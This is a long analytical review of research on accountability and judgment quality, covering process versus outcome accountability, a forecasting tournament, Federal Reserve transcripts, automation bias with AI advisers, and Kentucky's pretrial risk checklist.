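Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared the two kinds of accountability in *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality* (1996), where participants judged other people's attitudes. Reviewers often cite the study in favor of process accountability, but its results were mixed. According to *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017), process accountability did not improve overall accuracy in either of the 1996 study's two experiments, improving only calibration in the first and only discrimination in the second.

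Calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy that Tetlock and Kim also studied, is different from discrimination, the ability to give true statements higher probabilities than false ones. If half of a set of statements are true, someone who gives each a probability of 50 percent has perfect calibration but no discrimination. If process accountability reliably improved judgment, we would expect it to improve the same component both times. Process-accountable participants also used irrelevant information more often, much like the students who considered Robert's tennis when predicting his grades.

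### Which tasks benefit

In *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) proposed that whether process or outcome accountability works better depends on the task. They studied judgments that combine several clues, such as grading an essay on its reasoning and its style. In some tasks, each clue adds a fixed amount to the answer, and people do well by working out how much each one counts. In others, the effect of one clue depends on the others. For example, a week without heating matters more in January than in July, so a committee member can't award a fixed number of points for each day. People often handle such tasks by remembering similar cases.

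Hoffmann and colleagues report that holding people accountable for their process rather than their outcome produced more accurate judgments in de Langhe's additive tasks, but not in a task that required more than adding up the clues. The benefit came from applying a rule more consistently, and it appeared among people who scored low on a scale of rational thinking. This suggests that having to explain a method helps people who would otherwise apply it carelessly.

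But a comparison between process and outcome accountability can't show whether one helps or the other harms. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore compared process accountability with no special instructions. Participants learned to estimate how poisonous imaginary bugs were, on a scale from 0 to 50, from four features such as leg length and the number of spots. Each feature had a value from 0 to 5. For the 110 participants in the second experiment, the features simply added up:

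toxicity = 4x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄

For the 144 participants in the first, they also multiplied one another:

toxicity = (4x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄ + 2x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄) / 8.5

In the additive version, raising x₁ from 0 to 5 always adds 20 points. In the other version, it adds about 2 points if the other features are absent, but about 32 if x₂ and x₃ are at their maximum.

Participants made 250 practice judgments and saw the right answer after each. For 20 of these, chosen at random, those in the accountable group had to explain their judgment so that another person could reproduce it. Everyone then judged new bugs without feedback. Hoffmann and colleagues expected justification to push people toward explicit rules, improving their judgments in the additive task and worsening them in the other task.

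Having to justify their judgments did not make people more accurate or more likely to use explicit rules. In the additive task, the typical error on new bugs was 6.2 points in the accountable group and 5.8 in the control group. The data were about eleven times as likely if justification had no effect as if it improved accuracy. In the other task, the errors were 6.2 and 5.5, which was not a reliable difference either. Accountable people became slightly less confident just after explaining a judgment. Those who gave better explanations were no more accurate than those who gave worse ones.

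Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that earlier studies favored process accountability because outcome accountability made people's judgments worse. Their own design makes this hard to judge, as they partly acknowledge. Everyone earned money for accuracy, so both groups were under some pressure to get good results, and the accountable group also had to explain itself. The explanations also resembled instructions more than a defense. Participants were telling a stranger how to rate a bug and, like Zajonc's participants, may have had no reason to prepare for criticism.

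### Rituals, bad luck and gaming

The experimenters knew the right answers to the laboratory tasks. Intelligence analysts have to predict wars and revolutions, which they often get wrong despite good reasoning and sometimes get right despite bad reasoning. Tetlock and Mellers considered how to hold them accountable.

American intelligence agencies mostly relied on process accountability. A 2007 directive told analysts to describe the reliability of their sources, state their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives where appropriate. These are sensible habits, but an analyst can satisfy the directive by adding a paragraph about an alternative she never took seriously. Tetlock and Mellers warn that process rules can turn into rituals, with colleagues approving one another's work and analysts focusing on looking rigorous to their superiors. The majority may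 also call a dissenter's reasoning deficient because they dislike her conclusion. If she is also judged on accuracy, she has a chance to prove them wrong.

Outcome accountability can punish an analyst who correctly called a coup unlikely if the coup then happens, and reward one who predicted it for a foolish reason. Analysts who fear this may stay close to the consensus, since an agency can't easily fire everyone. Those who have already made bold predictions may insist that they were only wrong about the timing. A warning can also turn out to be false because policy makers acted on it and prevented the predicted event.

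People can also manipulate outcome measures. Tetlock and Mellers give the example of managers at the food company H. J. Heinz, who received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. They produced steady growth by shifting the timing of shipments and paying for services they had not yet received, at a cost to the company. A manager of analysts could do something similar by adding easy questions to those her team forecasts.

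In a companion article, *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) describe what happens when critics react to one failure at a time. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, critics blamed intelligence agencies for missing a threat. After the invasion of Iraq, they blamed them for reporting weapons that did not exist. An agency can respond to the first complaint by issuing warnings on weaker evidence, and to the second by demanding stronger evidence. But these changes only trade missed threats for false alarms, or the reverse, without making analysts better at telling real threats from harmless activity. Tetlock and Mellers argue that this kind of pressure leads agencies to defend their past judgments and tell policy makers what they want to hear.

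Having to justify a decision process may make people more sensitive to what almost happened, though in principle it should free them from worrying about luck. In *Accountability and Close-Call Counterfactuals* (2000), Keith Markman and Tetlock compared investors who answered for their decision process with investors who answered only for results. The process group was less satisfied with a winning decision that had nearly lost, and put less money into investments that had nearly failed. This wasn't necessarily a mistake, since a near miss can be useful information about risk.

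Tetlock and Mellers did not conclude that either kind was best. They noted that people tend to demand outcome measures from organizations they distrust. Critics of big companies want numerical targets for hiring minorities, and critics of public schools want test scores. To get past such loyalties, they recommended experiments, including some on hybrids of the two kinds of accountability.

### A ten-month forecasting tournament

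Chang, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues ran such an experiment in a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. Between August 2014 and June 2015, 1,850 people could answer up to 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June. They gave probabilities, which they could update until a question closed, and could write justifications. About a third worked alone and the rest in teams.

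The researchers randomly assigned people to answer for outcomes, process or both. Everyone first took the same 90-minute course, which covered skills such as checking how often similar events had happened before. The outcome group answered only for accuracy. The process group received a score out of 100, half of which measured behavior that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating often and linking to sources. The other half came from forecasters outside the experiment, who rated how useful the written justifications were and how well they applied the course. For the hybrid group, accuracy and process counted equally.

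Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score. For each possible answer to a question, they subtracted the result (1 if it happened, 0 if not) from the forecast probability and squared the difference, then added up the squares. Someone who gives an event a 75 percent chance of happening, and so a 25 percent chance of not happening, scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125 if it happens. A perfect forecast scores 0, a fifty-fifty guess scores 0.5, and complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 2.

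The table shows the score of each group's averaged forecasts and how often people changed their own forecast after reading a member's justification.

| Accountable for | Brier score (lower is better) | Readings that changed a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

The outcome group was the most accurate, and the process group was reliably worse than the other two. The gap between the outcome and process groups was fairly small. On questions with two possible answers, it is like the difference between always giving a 63 percent chance to what actually happened, which scores about 0.277, and always giving it 59 percent, which scores about 0.33. Among individual forecasters the gap was smaller (0.018 points), and it disappeared on a second measure of accuracy. Individual forecasters in the hybrid group did about as well as those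 in the outcome group.

The advantage of outcome accountability grew over time. Individuals in the outcome and process groups were about equally accurate on questions that appeared early in the season, but those in the outcome group did better on later ones. The gap between the groups' averaged forecasts also widened while a question was open. Chang and colleagues had predicted this, on the theory that people who answer for results experiment until they find what works, while people who answer for process stick to the approved methods. Single-session experiments would not show such an advantage, since their participants have little chance to learn from their mistakes.

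Feedback could also explain the growing gap. The outcome and hybrid groups received accuracy scores whenever one of their questions closed, about three times a month. The process group learned what had happened but saw its detailed accuracy scores only after the season, so until then its members would have had to work out for themselves how well they were doing. More people also left the process group, though it isn't clear which way this would have shifted the results.

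The comparison with people who had no accountability is weaker. Those people scored 0.411, against 0.282 for an outcome-accountable group, but they received no training or feedback. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the researchers assigned them at random. A separate comparison suggests the missing training mattered little, but the missing feedback may have mattered a lot.

The process group's strength was in sharing knowledge. Its justifications persuaded more readers to change their forecasts, and across all groups such changes improved accuracy 85 percent of the time. That persuasiveness is useful to an organization, although a change prompted by the process group improved accuracy no more than one prompted by the outcome group.

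One result resembles the ritual that Tetlock and Mellers feared. In every group, people who reported using the course's methods forecast more accurately. The process group had the strongest reason to use them, yet it was the least accurate. Perhaps, unlike the other groups, its members used the methods to earn points rather than because they helped.

Forecasters in the tournament did not know what their raters thought about North Korea, but they knew which methods the raters had learned, so the tournament was not a test of Tetlock's unknown audience. Chang and colleagues place this arrangement midway between tight process accountability, which fixes every step, and the loose kind common in laboratories. The results are therefore better evidence about offices with approved procedures than about the self-criticism that an unpredictable questioner may produce.

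### When no outcome can settle the matter

Later events can show whether a forecast about a missile test was right, but they can't show whether the building manager deserved more blame than the tenant. An organization that wants outcome accountability for moral judgments therefore needs a substitute for the right answer. The obvious substitute is other people's opinions, which Lu and colleagues used in their outcome condition.

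An appeals panel is a similar substitute. If a committee member is judged by how often his decisions are upheld on appeal, and the panel usually sides with managers, he can improve his record by siding with managers too. He then knows his audience's views and is under pressure to agree with them rather than to be right, so if the panel is biased, his record improves when he shares its bias.

Process accountability doesn't need a right answer, but without one, nobody can check whether the required process leads to accurate judgments. The tournament's organizers chose their process measures by checking which habits had gone with accurate forecasts over three years. Moral judgments have no accuracy scores, so reviewers would have to rely on the explanation itself, even though better explanations did not go with better judgments in Hoffmann's experiments, and the tournament's most persuasive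 group was its least accurate.

Some questions in moral cases do have answers. The association can establish whether the plumber came, and in the spring it can check a forecast about whether the manager will ignore the next request. Tetlock and Mellers recommend separating such questions from disagreements about which mistakes are worse. For example, if the committee considers it three times as bad to reject a genuine complaint as to uphold a false one, and p is the probability that the complaint is genuine, upholding it is the better choice when 3p is greater than 1 − p, that is, when p is above 25 percent. The association can check whether a member's probabilities are realistic, but it can only ask him to justify treating one mistake as three times as bad as the other.

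It can also look for favoritism without knowing who was right. If members who owe the manager a favor repeatedly judge him more leniently than other members who read the same files, the favor is probably affecting their judgment. This would take many cases, since two honest people can disagree about one. But members would then have to answer for the pattern of their judgments as well as for how well they explain them.

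## Evidence from professionals, organizations and literature reviews

Most participants in the experiments on accountability were students who judged invented cases for an audience they would probably never meet again. Professionals have training and experience, and they usually answer to colleagues and superiors whose opinions they have had years to learn. They may gain less from accountability than students do, and few may ever face an audience whose views they don't know.

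### Judging a bankruptcy

In *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes*, the Dutch public administration scholar Thomas Schillemans adapted Tetlock's murder-trial experiment for professionals. He replaced the murder suspect with the chief executive of a bankrupt semipublic organization and asked participants how likely it was that the executive had mismanaged it. Several Dutch organizations in social housing, education and health care had run into similar trouble, but he set the story in Germany to keep the details of Dutch law out of it.

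Participants read 18 pieces of evidence, nine against the executive and nine in favor. Some read the incriminating evidence last, some read it first, and others read the two kinds mixed together. They had limited time and could not take notes or turn back. They then rated the likelihood of mismanagement from 0 to 100 and justified their answer with everything relevant they could remember.

Schillemans first ran the experiment with 86 students and 77 professional regulators. He told some of them in writing that an outside expert or the organization itself would assess their judgment, but this had no effect on how they did. In discussions afterward, he learned that some participants had missed or disregarded the instruction, which he had placed among the other information. The same could easily happen in an office. If the rule that the chair may ask members for their reasons is on page 40 of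 the housing association's handbook, a member who never reads that page may not expect to be asked.

For a third sample of 85 judges and other legal professionals, he made the instruction more noticeable. The accountable participants expected to explain their judgments face to face to the peers and professors at the workshop they were attending. They spent more time on the task, recalled more arguments correctly (p = .008) and made fewer mistakes (p = .027), such as citing arguments that were not in the case.

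Accountable participants probably did read more carefully. Schillemans counted the arguments in people's written justifications, so these participants may have had more correct arguments just because they wrote down more of what they remembered. But that wouldn't explain why they also made fewer mistakes, since someone who writes more has more chances to get something wrong.

Accountability did not change their style of reasoning, the outcome closest to what Tetlock's model predicts will change. However, the measure only separated answers that listed arguments from answers that related and weighed them, so it could have missed an improvement that the seven-point complexity scale would have detected.

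The sample was also small. Schillemans aimed for at least as many participants as Tetlock's 72, and did not calculate how large an effect he could detect. If the two groups were about equal in size, accountability improved recall by about 0.6 standard deviations, but the true effect could plausibly be from 0.2 to 1.0. It reduced mistakes by about 0.5 standard deviations, with a plausible range from almost zero to 0.9, and this result would not be statistically significant after the usual correction for testing three outcomes. An experiment of this size would fail to detect a true effect of 0.3 standard deviations about seven times out of ten.

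The third sample differed from the second in both its members and its instructions. The regulators might also have responded to a face-to-face audience, but the experiment showed a benefit only for judges and lawyers.

Schillemans's study also leaves open whether accountability corrects the primacy effect that Tetlock had studied. People in the first two samples showed a recency effect instead, judging the executive more harshly if they had read the incriminating evidence last (p = .013). This tendency was, if anything, stronger among the professionals. Schillemans suggests that the direction changed because Tetlock's participants had two minutes to think before recalling the evidence, and his own did not. According to the abstract, accountability prevented this recency effect, but the test in the results section covers only the two samples in which the accountability instruction had failed.

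The regulators did recall the evidence more accurately than the students. Almost half of them made no mistakes, compared with 8 percent of students, though the case may have been more familiar to the regulators. People who already read carefully have less room to improve when asked to explain their reasons.

### Advertising staff and their supervisors

In *Do the Right Thing*, Brown (1999) studied professionals who had a much better idea of what their audience wanted than the judges did, since the judges could not have known what their colleagues thought of an invented bankruptcy. Employees of several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about ads. They first judged 12 ads privately, then received research data and predicted how much consumers would like each ad. Brown varied how informative the research was and how accountable participants expected to be for their predictions.

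At the agencies, accountable researchers and account managers gave the research data more weight than their unaccountable colleagues did, while accountable creative staff gave it less. Brown attributes this difference to their supervisors, who tend to like quantitative analysis in research and account service but prefer empathy and personal judgment in creative departments. Brown calls the result "policy bolstering," meaning that people favor the decision-making method their own audience favors.

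The employees knew how a supervisor thought people should judge ads, so they didn't need to know what she thought of a particular ad. A leader who gives no opinion on a case can therefore still be an audience with known views, like the chair who likes to see a completed checklist.

Brown's explanation is plausible, but the experiment could not assign people to departments at random. A copywriter who expects to explain herself may rely on personal judgment because she knows how to explain it, regardless of what her supervisor prefers. Researchers could test the explanation more cleanly by telling people in the same department that their audience prefers either numbers or intuition, then checking whether this changes their predictions.

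When the research was uninformative, accountable advertising staff relied more on their own judgment, so they had evidently noticed that the data were poor. Tetlock and Boettger's students did worse, letting a fictional student's tennis affect their predictions of his grades. But accountability also made the advertising staff more confident, whether or not their predictions were accurate, whereas Tetlock and Kim had found that it made confidence more realistic. Someone who has found an argument that her boss will accept might take that as evidence that her prediction is accurate.

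Colleagues can learn each other's views by remembering past decisions, talking informally and noticing who gets promoted. In performance appraisal, a manager may know what her own boss thinks of an employee, and she can guess what the employee hopes to read. *The effects of the leader–member exchange relationship on rater accountability* (2017), a theoretical article, treats the effects of accountability as depending on the rater's relationship with the audience. Leaders often announce their views in advance. Laurence Meyer, a former governor of the US Federal Reserve, recalled that in the week before a policy meeting the chairman would visit each governor's office and explain which way he was leaning.

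### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

Meyer was describing the run-up to meetings of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), whose 19 members discuss where to set American interest rates. In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017) studied how members' speech changed when they discovered that the public would be able to read it.

Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes. Members believed that the staff later erased the tapes, but the staff had also kept typed transcripts. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, revealed this in October 1993 under pressure from Congress. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and members could expect it to do the same with new ones. Greenspan had warned that publication would leave only "a sterile set of bland pronouncements."

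Each meeting had two main discussions. In the first, which members had prepared for over several weeks, they described the state of the economy and Greenspan said little. Greenspan opened the second by proposing a policy, and the others responded, so in Tetlock's terms he was then an audience with known views. The future readers of the transcripts were another audience, whose views members could only guess.

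Hansen and colleagues compared the four years before the revelation with the four years after. In the policy discussion, members used more words and more numbers but asked fewer questions. They also made about one fewer statement per meeting, down from an average of 6.31. This looks like a change from conversation to prepared speeches. But the Fed also began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993, which may have removed some short remarks. The economy had changed too.

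To deal with this, the researchers compared newcomers with veterans at the same meetings. They reasoned that newcomers have more to prove to outsiders and should react more strongly to publication. For each measure of speech, y, they estimated this equation:

yᵢₜ = αᵢ + δₜ + ηEᵢₜ + φ(Tₜ × Eᵢₜ) + εᵢₜ

Here i is a member and t is a meeting. αᵢ captures the member's usual habits, and δₜ captures anything that affected everyone at that meeting. E is the member's years of experience at the Fed, T is 1 from November 1993 and 0 before, and ε is the unexplained remainder. The number of interest, φ, measures how much the effect of a year's experience changed after the revelation. If publication increased a behavior more among newcomers than among veterans, φ is negative.

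φ was −0.21 for the count of numbers that members mentioned when discussing the economy. A newcomer's count therefore rose by 4.2 (20 × 0.21) more than that of a colleague with 20 more years of experience. That is about half the earlier average of 8.32. The table shows the main changes among newcomers compared with veterans.

| Discussion | Measure | Change among newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Numbers mentioned | More |
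| Economy | Talk about data | More |
| Economy | Range of topics | Wider |
| Policy | Statements and questions | Fewer |
| Policy | Range of topics | Narrower |
| Policy | Predicted chance of not dissenting from Greenspan | Higher |

Hansen and colleagues interpret the changes in the first discussion as better preparation and those in the second as conformity. Tetlock's model would predict much the same pattern, because members prepared more when they had no position to copy and stood out less when they had one. But the researchers based their predictions on economic theories about people who want to look competent to future employers. The two discussions also differed in other ways. Members could prepare a speech about the economy at home, but they had to respond to Greenspan's proposal on the spot.

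The figure of 4.2 is weaker evidence of better preparation than it appears. When the researchers pretended that the revelation had happened in October 1990, they found almost no significant effects, as they had hoped. But the gap between newcomers and veterans in their use of numbers was about as large as the one they found using the real date, though not statistically significant, so some of the later gap may have been noise. Mentioning more figures could also be a way to look well prepared to future readers.

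The measure of dissent was indirect. The economist Ellen Meade had read the transcripts from 1989 to 1997 and recorded whether members agreed with Greenspan's proposal or wanted a higher or lower interest rate. Hansen and colleagues used a statistical model to find which topics went with disagreement, then estimated how likely each member was to dissent from the topics that member discussed. When they used Meade's records instead, newcomers again seemed to dissent less, but the difference was not significant. The drop in newcomers' statements and questions is more direct evidence that they held back, though people reading from a script would also interrupt less.

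The researchers then asked whether publication had made newcomers' contributions more or less useful. They measured a member's influence by how closely the topics he discussed matched those others discussed later. Newcomers became more influential, both within a meeting and from one meeting to the next. The researchers concluded that the benefit of preparation was probably at least as large as the harm from conformity.

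Conformity could have produced some of this apparent influence. Committees often return to the same topics, so if newcomers stick to what everyone is discussing at one meeting, their remarks will also resemble what others say at the next. The within-meeting measure is less open to this objection because it compares what newcomers said about the economy with what others then said about policy. Even real influence would not show that interest rate decisions improved, and Hansen and colleagues do not claim that they did.

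They point to the Bank of England as an example of how to encourage preparation without encouraging conformity. Its policy committee debates freely on the first day of a meeting and reads out prepared statements on the second. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day after an eight-year delay, but not transcripts of the first. The housing association could similarly record each member's final reasons without recording who said what in the discussion beforehand.

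### What the reviews cover

In *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, Aleksovska, Schillemans and Grimmelikhuijsen (2019) summarized 266 experiments from 211 articles published between 1970 and 2016. They found that accountability has many desirable effects on how people make decisions and behave, but cautioned that the findings don't always carry over to government.

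Schillemans reports that 83 percent of the research in this review took place in laboratories and 73 percent used student samples. The effects were consistently larger among students than among professionals. Students are more inclined to do what an experimenter seems to want, which alone may explain why accountability affects them more. The most common finding was that accountable people took longer to decide. People can use the extra time to think carefully, but also to look for better excuses.

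The figure of 266 experiments greatly overstates the evidence about unknown audiences. The articles, listed in a supplement to Aleksovska (2019), include research on bargaining, auditing, shopping and feedback among soccer players aged 10 to 12. Only a fraction of the experiments can have compared an audience with known views to one with unknown views. The CPA-project's *Research resources* page has a searchable database of all 266, so a researcher could pick out the relevant ones and pool their results.

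The reviewers searched for published articles and books, and for conference papers. Such a search would not normally find a student thesis with a null result, like Ploger's. If researchers are more likely to publish an experiment when accountability appears to work, a review of published experiments will make accountability look more effective than it is.

Research on performance ratings is closer to ordinary office life. Mero and Motowidlo (1995), in *Effects of Rater Accountability on the Accuracy and the Favorability of Performance*, had 247 undergraduates work through a simulated manager's in-tray and watch a videotaped simulation, in two sessions over two weeks. Harari and Rudolph (2017), in *The effect of rater accountability on performance ratings*, statistically combined the results of many such studies in a meta-analysis. Schillemans cites both as evidence that accountability can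 make judgments more accurate.

Mero and Motowidlo studied the accuracy and favorability of ratings separately. This distinction matters because accountability can change a manager's ratings without making her a better judge of employees' work. If she has to explain a low rating to the employee, she can raise it to avoid an unpleasant conversation. She can lower the same rating if she has to explain it to a boss who thinks the department is too lenient.

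A more recent meta-analysis, *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022), compares accountability for results with accountability for procedure. That distinction is separate from whether people know their audience's views.

### How much weight the classic findings can bear

The claim that unknown audiences make people more even-handed depends heavily on a few comparisons between small groups. In the 1989 experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, each group had about 40 people. Before committing themselves, those facing an unknown audience scored about 0.34 points higher on complexity than those facing a liberal or a conservative. Based on the spread implied by the published test statistics, that difference is about 0.6 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.2 to 1.0, so the true effect could be quite small or substantial.

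Small groups also tend to produce exaggerated results. With 40 people in each of two groups, a difference has to reach about 0.45 standard deviations to be statistically significant. With ten in each, as in Corneille and colleagues' essay experiment, it has to reach about 0.94. If the true effect is smaller than the required difference, an experiment can detect it only by overestimating it. If journals prefer significant results, people will read the overestimates.

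Psychologists now often preregister their experiments, publicly recording their predictions and planned analyses before collecting data. This makes it harder to try several analyses and report only the one that worked. Hardly any psychologists preregistered in the 1980s. The 1989 experiment included four political issues, two measures of complex thinking and several personality scales, which gave the researchers many possible analyses to choose from. In the experiment's favor, the main predictions followed from a model that Tetlock had published four years earlier, and he and his coauthors reported several predictions that failed.

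Direct replications would help more than arguments about old methods, but the attempts described so far have not repeated the full comparison because neither Ploger nor Schillemans included an audience with known views.

In *Accountable for What?*, Aleksovska came closer to comparing audiences with known and unknown views, but she varied the rules people had to follow instead of what they knew about their audience. She asked 151 graduates of a public administration program, most of whom worked in government, to choose one of three projects for reducing plastic waste and justify the choice in writing. Some had detailed criteria, some had general ones, and others had to rely on their professional experience. If detailed criteria work like an audience with known views, people who had them should have thought less hard. But they did not differ reliably from the others in how long they took, how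 much they wrote or how complex their reasoning was.

Aleksovska repeated the experiment with 84 students in classrooms, where everyone knew that she might call on them to explain their choice to the class. Students with detailed criteria wrote shorter justifications than students with none, but the complexity of the justifications and the time students took to decide again did not differ reliably. Students with detailed criteria were also not significantly more likely to say that they had specific criteria to follow (p = .58), so the two groups may not have seen their situations differently. By her calculations, the first experiment had a 75 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and the second had a 59 percent chance. Neither experiment is strong evidence against Tetlock's model, especially since a rule may not affect people the way a person does.

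Researchers outside Tetlock's team have found some support for the model. Aleksovska cites experiments in which people who did not know their audience's expectations took longer to decide, or gathered more information, than people who knew them. These findings support the idea that people work harder when they don't know what their audience expects. They are weaker evidence that people become more even-handed, since someone can also gather information to build a stronger case for one side.

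Newer and larger experiments on related questions give reason to be cautious about findings from small, short experiments. Lu and colleagues found no sign that accountability reduced self-interest bias. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues could not reproduce the benefit of process accountability for people with failing projects. In the forecasting tournament of Chang and colleagues, process accountability did worse than outcome accountability. None of these studies compared known with unknown audiences.

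The strongest evidence is that people adapt to an audience whose views they know. The attitude shifts in the 1989 experiment were large, and the advertising staff and the Fed's newcomers behaved consistently with this pattern. There is also reasonable evidence, some of it from judges, that accountable people take more time and pay more attention. It is plausible that an audience with unknown views specifically makes people consider both sides, but the evidence comes mainly from experiments by Tetlock and his coauthors. The effect is probably smaller among professionals than among the students they tested.

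A convincing replication would not be very difficult. If the true difference is 0.3 standard deviations, half the difference estimated from the 1989 data, researchers would need about 175 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Three groups (no audience, an unknown audience and a known one) would require about 525 people in total. A large housing association could also run a version with its own staff. For each new complaint, it could randomly decide whether the chair gives her opinion before or after the members write down their reasons. Someone who doesn't know the order could then score what they wrote.

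## People who must justify decisions made with AI advice

In 2000, Linda Skitka, who had worked with Tetlock on the 1989 experiment, published *Accountability and automation bias* with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Automation bias means relying on an automated aid instead of checking the evidence. It leads people to make omission errors, where they miss a problem because the aid did not point it out, and commission errors, where they follow the aid's advice even though better information contradicts it.

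In the experiment, students did a simulated flying task with the help of an imperfect aid. Some expected to answer for their overall performance, others for the accuracy of their decisions, their response speed, or how well they tracked a moving target. The rest did not have to answer for anything. Accountability for overall performance or accuracy reduced automation bias, but accountability for speed or tracking did not.

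People apparently focused on whatever they were accountable for. Students who were accountable for tracking had a reason to watch the target and leave the gauges to the aid. If the housing association starts using an AI model to recommend rulings and judges its committee members by how many complaints they close, they will have a similar reason to accept the recommendations without reading them.

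### Following an aid that is known to be unreliable

Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment that shows how strong this bias can be when people aren't held accountable. Eighty students kept a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and several gauges. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid sometimes made mistakes and that the instruments never did.

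The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid gave advice that the instruments contradicted. Students followed this bad advice 3.92 times on average, and 23 percent of them followed it every time.

These students underestimated the aid's accuracy, believing that about 82 percent of its recommendations were correct when 94 percent were. Knowing that a machine makes mistakes is evidently not enough to make people look for them. Still, the aid helped overall, since students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. An accountability rule that made people ignore the aid would have removed this advantage.

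In a 1998 study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. But pilots who reported feeling accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors.

The researchers found this second result in an analysis they had not planned, and it doesn't show that feeling accountable makes pilots careful, because careful pilots may simply feel more responsible. The first result is also hard to interpret. An airline pilot already answers to an employer, a regulator and the passengers, so an experimenter can't add much accountability. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, an earlier conference paper by the same team (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), likewise refers to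 people who "perceived themselves as accountable." Announcing a rule doesn't guarantee that an organization's staff will feel accountable.

The aids in these studies announced events and recommended actions. A current AI model can also write plausible reasons for its recommendation. A student who had to explain why he ignored a gauge would have had to think of his own excuse, but a committee member with an AI adviser could copy the model's reasons. Accountability may therefore reduce automation bias less now than it did in 2000, whether or not those reasons can be trusted.

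### Recent research on AI advice

Researchers have done little to study how expecting to justify a decision affects bias in people who use AI advice. In a thesis at Arizona State University, Wilkins remarked on how little accountability research covered people working with automation. More recent work on AI advisers has mostly concerned other subjects. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a paper on how people choose between AI advisers, describes earlier research as focusing on the accuracy of the advice, the explanations given with it and how trustworthy the adviser seems. It also cites evidence that people scrutinize an AI model's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion.

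These studies' methods would still suit an experiment on justification. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants made 50 predictions with advice from a panel of AI models. They answered, saw the advice, and could then change their answer. When participants initially disagreed with the panel, the researchers measured how often they rightly switched and how often they rightly kept their own answer. Afterward, participants reported whether they had felt pressured by the AI advisers.

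Researchers can't always observe a person's initial answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) includes data from studies in which only some people received AI advice. For these studies, the researchers estimated how often people accepted advice by comparing the two groups' decisions on the same case. They, too, calculated separate rates for correct and incorrect advice.

A bad justification rule can look successful if the rates of accepting good and bad advice are not measured separately. Suppose that committee members disagree with an AI model in 100 cases, that the model is right in 70 of them, and that members accept its advice 60 percent of the time whether it is right or wrong. They will rule correctly in 54 cases (42 where they accept good advice and 12 where they reject bad advice). Now suppose that a new rule makes disagreeing so tiresome that they accept the advice 90 percent of the time.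 They will rule correctly in 66 cases, although they are no better at telling good advice from bad and now accept 27 of the 30 bad recommendations instead of 18. If the model later gets worse and is right in only 30 of the 100 cases, the same rule will reduce correct rulings from 46 to 34.

A convincing experiment would randomly assign people to give reasons for every decision, only for decisions that depart from the AI advice, or for none, and would report both rates. It should also include cases where people would have made the same mistake as the model on their own, since measures based on disagreement leave those out.

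### Giving reasons only for disagreement

Organizations that want people to take AI advice seriously may ask for reasons only when someone rejects it. This saves time, because most decisions need no explanation, but it also means that following the recommendation is sure to be acceptable. Even if a committee member has no idea what the chair thinks of a complaint, he knows that she will not question him if he agrees with the AI model. In Tetlock's terms, the rule makes an audience with unknown views almost equivalent to one with known views.

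The rule also requires the least thought where automation bias does the most harm. A member who reads the plumber's log and finds a mistake in the recommendation has to write a paragraph explaining the decision, but a member can accept the same wrong recommendation without opening the file or explaining anything.

Fear of blame can have the same effect without any formal rule. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) quotes a school therapist on ignoring an algorithm that rates a student as high risk: "you're just going to let them go?" If the therapist ignores the rating and the student comes to harm, she will have to explain why she thought she knew better, but if she follows it and it is wrong, she can point to the algorithm.

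### Kentucky's bail law

Kentucky adopted a rule of this kind for bail decisions in 2011. It was among the first states to require judges to use a risk assessment before trial, according to The Intercept (2020). The assessment was a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions rather than a machine learning model, but judges faced much the same choice as people who receive AI advice.

*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the checklist. A defendant scored 7 points for having another case pending, 2 for past misdemeanor convictions, 2 for a history of drug or alcohol abuse and 1 for having no verified means of support. A defendant with all four scored 12, which counted as moderate risk. One past failure to appear in court on a criminal charge raised the total to 14, which counted as high risk. The judge heard only the risk level.

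Within 24 hours of an arrest, a pretrial officer employed by the court described the case to a judge over the phone, and the judge set bail a few minutes later. The defendant did not take part. Before the law, the officer could choose whether to mention the risk level. From June 8, 2011, the law required the officer to mention it and recommended releasing low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

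Molyneaux (2024), in *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, notes that judges could always override the recommendation but had to give a reason. According to Albright, a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk", were enough in practice. That is hardly a justification, because the law applied to defendants who were unlikely to flee, and a judge who said "flight risk" was stating the conclusion without giving a reason for it.

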